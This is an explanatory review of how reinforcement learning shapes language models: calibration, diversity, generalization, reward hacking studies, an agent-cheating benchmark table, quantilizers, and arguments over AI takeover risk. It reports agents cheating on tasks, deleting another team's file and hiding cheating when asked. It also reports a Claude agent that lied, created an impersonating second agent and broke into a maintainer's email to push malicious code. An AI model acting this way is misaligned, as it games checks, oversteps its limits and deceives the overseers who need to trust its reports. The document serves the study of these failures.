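Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models attempt each problem k times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models often solved more with dozens or hundreds.

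For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, while the trained model always solves the first and never the second. Training has raised average accuracy on a single attempt from 10% to 50%. With 50 attempts, though, the original model has a 99.5% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only the first.

The loss of variety doesn't seem to be inevitable. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for longer, on a wider range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference point of its KL penalty. The model beat the original at many values of k and solved some problems that the original never solved. Lost variety can also sometimes be recovered without further training. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) asks a model to list several answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6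 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, to 0.074 afterwards.

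Such a loss can be easy to reverse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that a model trained on human feedback also looked badly calibrated, but that raising its temperature setting, which makes its probabilities less extreme, mostly corrected this. The model still gave higher probabilities to answers that were more likely to be right.

Automatic checks can reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 points on average. The model therefore scores best by always guessing, so training discourages it from admitting ignorance. The confidence that a model states alongside its answer doesn't affect the score, so it can drift during training.

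Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q and subtracted (q − c)² from the reward, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. With a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% costs 0.21 on average, while stating 90% costs 0.57. Calibration improved substantially on several sets of questions, with no loss of accuracy. It had cost the score nothing, which fits drift.

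The Gemini run and Damani and colleagues both added a penalty to the reward, with very different results. The Gemini run penalized words that usually accompany a shortcut, so the model could drop the words and keep the shortcut. Damani and colleagues compared each stated confidence with the correct answer, so the model could not lower its penalty just by sounding more modest. Developers can make this comparison only for questions whose answers they can check.

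Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's improvement to fewer hallucinations (false answers given as fact). This result is for a finished model and does not compare hallucinations before and after the same training. A model can also give fewer false answers without being better calibrated.

### Abilities that carried over

Training can also improve traits it does not score. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models on English pairs of toxic and harmless text, without a separate reward model. One model's rate of toxic continuations across 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. The researchers traced this to parts of the network that respond to toxic content in many languages. Training on English made those parts less active in the other languages too.

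*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training the same model on math alone. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check generally preserved or improved the model's performance in other areas, while imitating worked solutions often made it worse. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that models trained with reinforcement learning handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only on examples, but gave less varied answers.

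Training can carry over only partly to qualities it did not score, and it can make some of them worse. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a learned reward model and data that were more than 96% English. Their models could often follow instructions in other languages, though they sometimes replied in English. The models also got worse at several standard language tests, including translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of this loss without making people like the answers less, so most of the loss was probably incidental drift.

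Models can also keep solving problems honestly when training would reward cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to cheat on coding tasks. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model tries. If a model tries an exploit once in 100,000 attempts on average, a training run of 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never rewarding it. This protection is weak because a more capable model may find the exploit sooner. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploits learned during reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks, and that models could pass them on to other models.

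### Comparing finished models

Tests of finished models are harder to interpret because each model has gone through many kinds of training. Suppose a new model fails to report obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model did. If a simple instruction to report obstacles removes most of the omissions, the model was already able to report them, which would fit drift. But the result would fit a trade equally well if graders had preferred reports that sounded complete.

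Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using.

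| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be noise, but we can't tell what caused it because the models differ in size, original training text, rewards, practice tasks and safety training all at once. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer explains only part of the variation.

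A low score is also weak evidence that honesty survives when nobody scores it. Developers know about cheating and may have penalized it or removed the tasks that rewarded it, in which case honesty was not an unmeasured quality. To isolate the effect of a reward, researchers would have to train the same starting model several times with each reward and keep everything else the same. Google's comparison came close to this but included only one run of each kind.

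How often models cheat also depends on the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated on UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. In 17 experiments with six leading models, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) changed what agents saw without changing their training. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record.

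## What the engineering record predicts for reward models

A controlled comparison of two rewards is most convincing if the developer first makes a prediction about the result that the training run could prove wrong.

The engineering cases suggest that an unmeasured quality should survive optimization if the search space guarantees it or if it shares a cause with the score. It should get worse if it competes with the score for a limited resource, and drift otherwise. The developer has to decide which of these cases applies before training, because it is easy to pick whichever one fits the finished model.

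For a bracket, physics often settles the choice. For a language model, the developer can sample many answers to a prompt from the starting model and measure the reward r and the quality q of each. For the Boltzmann optimizer,

change in average q per unit of k = covariance of q and r

The covariance is positive if answers with a high reward tend to have more of the quality, and optimizing the reward should then increase the quality too. If the covariance is negative, optimization should raise the reward but lower the quality. If it is near zero, the quality should drift in no consistent direction.

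Suppose 5% of the starting model's answers admit uncertainty, and those answers each score half a point less than each of the rest. The covariance is about −0.024, so admissions should become rarer. They fall to 3.1% of answers at k = 1 and to about one in 2,800 at k = 10, according to the Boltzmann formula.

The sample predicts only the early part of training, because the covariance changes as the answers change. If a gold reward rises and then falls under a Boltzmann optimizer, it peaks where its covariance with the proxy falls to zero.

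### Five predictions

Each prediction in the table is for a particular reward, since a quality that one reward ignores may compete with another.

| Quality | Reward | Predicted outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Reward model trained on quick human judgments | Carried along for facts the judges can check, traded away for others | Verify a sample of both kinds of claim at several stages of training |
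| Brevity | Reward model trained on quick human judgments | Traded away | Compare the length of equally accurate answers, then limit length and see how far the reward falls |
| Readability of reasoning | Automatic check of the final answer | Left to drift | Repeat the training several times, then restore readability and see how far accuracy falls |
| Admission of uncertainty | Automatic check that gives 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know" | Traded away | Count admissions with and without a penalty for wrong answers |
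| Security of code | Tests of whether a program works, using only a memory-safe language | Memory safety guaranteed, other protections left to drift | Attack programs from several runs, then add speed to the reward and attack again |

A judge will probably notice if an answer puts Paris in Spain, but not if it invents the population of a village. An exact population may also look more expert than a rough one. The prediction fails if claims about familiar and obscure facts become equally accurate. That is possible, because training against toxic text in English also reduced it in other languages, and accuracy might spread in the same way.

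Optimizing against a reward model should make answers longer, because a longer answer has more room for things the judges like. If some runs make answers shorter, this prediction is wrong.

The prediction for readability is the least certain because existing experiments have conflicting results. Drift should leave readability at different levels in different runs, but readability could still fall in every run if there are far more unreadable ways to reach an answer than readable ones. In that case, restoring readability to its original level should reduce accuracy very little.

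We can predict a threshold for when a model admits uncertainty. If a wrong answer loses w points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above w/(1 + w). This threshold is 20% if a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, and 50% if it loses one point. A well-trained model should guess above the threshold and admit ignorance below it.

A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing outside its assigned memory, provided the developer forbids the language's unsafe features. Other protections, such as checking a user's input before passing it to a database, take only a few lines of code and rarely affect the tests. If programs are also scored on speed, removing these protections can raise the score, much as compilers make programs faster by deleting code that erases a secret key.

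### How far the analogy goes

These predictions mostly assume that the score accurately measures the qualities it covers. A stiffness calculation is nearly accurate, and engineers can find its errors, such as those at the corners in a checkerboard, by using a finer grid or building the part. A learned reward can be wrong about any answer, even on the qualities its judges cared about most, so a language model can lose a quality that its reward was supposed to include.

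The best engineering evidence on this problem comes from searches in which a network computed the score, such as PPAPlace's.

In another respect the analogy is too pessimistic. Li and colleagues' theorem for airfoils calls for more test points than free variables. Applied directly to language models, which have billions of adjustable parameters and usually far fewer training prompts, it would imply bad answers to almost every new prompt. But models trained to follow instructions in English can often follow them in other languages. Pretraining has presumably linked related prompts inside the network, so a change that improves one answer tends to affect similar answers.

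Starting from a pretrained model also restricts the search, because the model's text already resembles human writing. But the restriction is weaker than CryptOpt's, where no sequence of edits could produce code with the wrong kind of branch. A language model assigns some probability to almost every possible text, and further training can raise the probability of unreadable text. The model will therefore probably write readable English when that training begins, but may not by the time it ends.

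The KL penalty limits how far the model moves on average, but it does not set a separate limit for each answer. With a KL divergence of only 1 nat, an answer that used to appear once in a million samples can appear nearly once in ten.

### When people can't judge the output

Engineers inspect a design, reject it if something is wrong, and change the optimization problem. Collecting new human labels on a model's latest answers partly serves the same purpose, and four rounds of it reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. But a minimum thickness added by an engineer applies to every later design, while new labels are only examples from which the reward model has to generalize.

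Both methods depend on people noticing the fault. Suppose judges compare a sound answer with a flawed one that looks slightly better, and they notice the flaw 30% of the time. They will prefer the flawed answer in 70% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model will learn to score the flawed answer 0.85 points higher, since log(0.7/0.3) is 0.85. More labels make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. At k = 10, optimization multiplies the odds of the flawed answer relative to the sound one by about 4,800.

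If the flaw doesn't make the answer look more attractive, judges who miss it choose at random. Judges overall then prefer the sound answer 65% of the time, so the reward model ranks it higher. Repeated labeling can therefore work even when judges miss most flaws, but it fails when a flaw leads most judges to prefer the flawed answer.

Where a proof or physical test is available, developers can rely on it instead of human judgment. Trying Thompson's circuit on more chips, for example, would expose its weakness. But tests have a further limit for language models, which, unlike circuits or brackets, may behave well because they recognize the test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning that systems are already adjusting their behavior to what they think an evaluator wants.

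### Missing values and slightly wrong ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out a single human value could make the whole future worthless, though not every omission would. In one of his examples, a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of making discoveries without caring whether it had made any. He also argued that a lost value would not reappear by itself, because nothing outside human brains contains the information needed to recreate it.

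Yudkowsky's argument is about omission, the case that the theorems and the engineering examples also cover best. How much value an omission loses depends on how the values combine. In Neth's example the true value was x + y, so a search that ignored y still obtained the value from x. If the true value were x multiplied by y, the same search would end with a value of zero because it leaves y at zero, while an even split would be worth 11. Yudkowsky's examples are closer to the product, since a billion wonderful experiences may be worth little if they are all identical.

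*What is human morals and metamorals?* records objections from early readers. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky because we judge it by the values it gave us. Another reader agreed that relentless optimization of an imprecise goal would probably produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

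Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples set a value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. People might forget boredom when they write down their values from memory, as a child might forget the nose when drawing a face, but networks that learn faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. She also points out that people's values differ, so letting an AI system with values in the human range decide the future might be no worse than letting other people decide it. On this view, the important question is how close an AI system's values need to be to human values, and nobody knows the answer. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share our values, because its real values could be almost anything.

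Neth's example gives Grace some support, even if we multiply x by y. Optimizing a score that gives y half its proper weight leads to a state worth only 7% less than the best one, but at a tenth of the proper weight, the loss is 67%.

Her comparison with faces is weaker. An image generator produces typical faces, but an optimizer searches for the picture that scores highest as a face, which may not look like one. The airfoil network's predictions were highest for meaningless shapes, although it was accurate on ordinary ones.

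Similar values can also lead to very different outcomes under strong optimization. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical and negative utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about many ordinary decisions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

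Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different argument for the risk avoids them. According to *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments*, the dispute depends partly on how superintelligence arrives. A system that rapidly rewrites itself would probably become a strict maximizer. If many AI systems instead build their successors gradually, demand for trustworthy products may favor systems that optimize less strongly.

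Neither side can yet estimate how often training produces a disastrous error. Networks seem to favor simple functions, but Cross and colleagues explain that this tendency alone doesn't give a definite probability.

### Choosing from the top instead of taking the best

When nobody knows how accurate a score is, one option is to optimize it less. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a *quantilizer*, which ranks the available actions by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q. To illustrate the problem, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

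Suppose 10,000 trading plans are a fair sample of what human traders would do. The most profitable plan works by crashing the market, and the others are harmless. A maximizer always picks the plan that crashes the market. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks one of the 100 most profitable plans at random, so it causes a crash 1% of the time. With q = 10%, it picks from the top 1,000, and the risk falls to 0.1%. Picking from all 10,000 plans would reduce the risk to 0.01%, but would earn only average profits.

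A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original sample, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of simply imitating the sample. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

Best-of-n selection has the same limit, with n in place of 1/q. If a model gives a particular answer once in a million times, keeping the best of 100 answers raises that to at most once in 10,000, a much tighter limit than the KL penalty gave. Developers who use best-of-n are already using a method similar to the quantilizer, which *Quantilization* describes as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

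The guarantee depends on the quality of the original sample. If 1% of ordinary plans are harmful and also happen to be the most profitable, a 1% quantilizer will choose a harmful plan every time. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey sees reason for hope, because people may forget to penalize some failures but should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

Hard tasks are a more serious problem for quantilizers. A reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* says they suit tasks such as stacking blocks, where an action in the top 1% is good enough. If only one plan in a million would work, q has to be about one in a million, and the harm could then be a million times the original level.

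The limit also weakens when a system makes many choices. A quantilizer that picks from the top half at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. To avoid this, it has to rank whole plans or answers.

Engineers accept a similar loss of performance when they apply a knockdown factor to a shell's buckling load. They can set the factor from tests of real shells, but nobody has comparable data for choosing q in a powerful AI system.

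### Does a trained model look for flaws in its evaluator?

Quantilizers restrain an agent that would otherwise search for the highest score. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks designers should avoid building such an agent. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022), he imagines an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person thinks its plan will produce. This agent gains from any plan that makes the person overestimate the number.

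Turner thinks it is extremely hard to build an evaluator that no plan can fool. He also thinks it is unnecessary, because the evaluator is used to train the agent, and the agent doesn't have to end up caring about evaluations. Someone whose parents praised honesty may grow up to value honesty, and would then have no reason to lie for praise. Similarly, an agent that valued diamonds would end up with fewer of them if it fooled its evaluator.

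One reply is that training could instill the wrong idea of a diamond. The agent might then fill warehouses with some cheap crystal that fits its idea, without trying to fool anyone. The damage depends on how widely the agent searches and how wrong its idea is, which brings back the dispute between Yudkowsky and Grace.

The engineering record suggests another limit to Turner's argument. The program that designed Drela's airfoils exploited his test points because it was searching for low drag, even though the airfoils themselves had no aims. Training can likewise select answers that a reward model scores too highly, even if the language model never considers its reward. Turner's argument therefore gives no reason to expect less overoptimization during training. It bears more on what a model does afterwards, when it meets new opportunities to deceive people and no reward model is scoring it.

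### Christiano's warning

According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard human feedback as a temporary fix. It rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading.

His example came from a UK AISI evaluation. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When a maintainer of the software obstructed it, the agent lied and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the change. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

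Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. On a podcast a week later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and repairs to faulty rewards should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

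The engineering cases support the first step of his argument, that a strong search on an incomplete score often finds unwanted ways to raise it. They can't provide the odds of a takeover, which also depend on how capable models become, whether they pursue high scores outside training, and whether people can stop them. The Claude agent's behavior is good evidence that a model may treat people as obstacles, but one case can't show how common this is.

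One reply is Turner's argument that training a model for high scores need not produce a model whose goal is to get them. Another is Grace's argument that if strict maximizers tend to cause damage, buyers have a reason to prefer systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly. She admits that this incentive would be weaker when the damage falls on someone other than the buyer.

Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he expects to take months. He said on the same podcast that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His expectation about graders is easier to test than his estimate of the odds of a takeover. He will have been too pessimistic about graders if better ones keep reducing cheating well beyond the next few generations,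 even on work that people can't judge without help.
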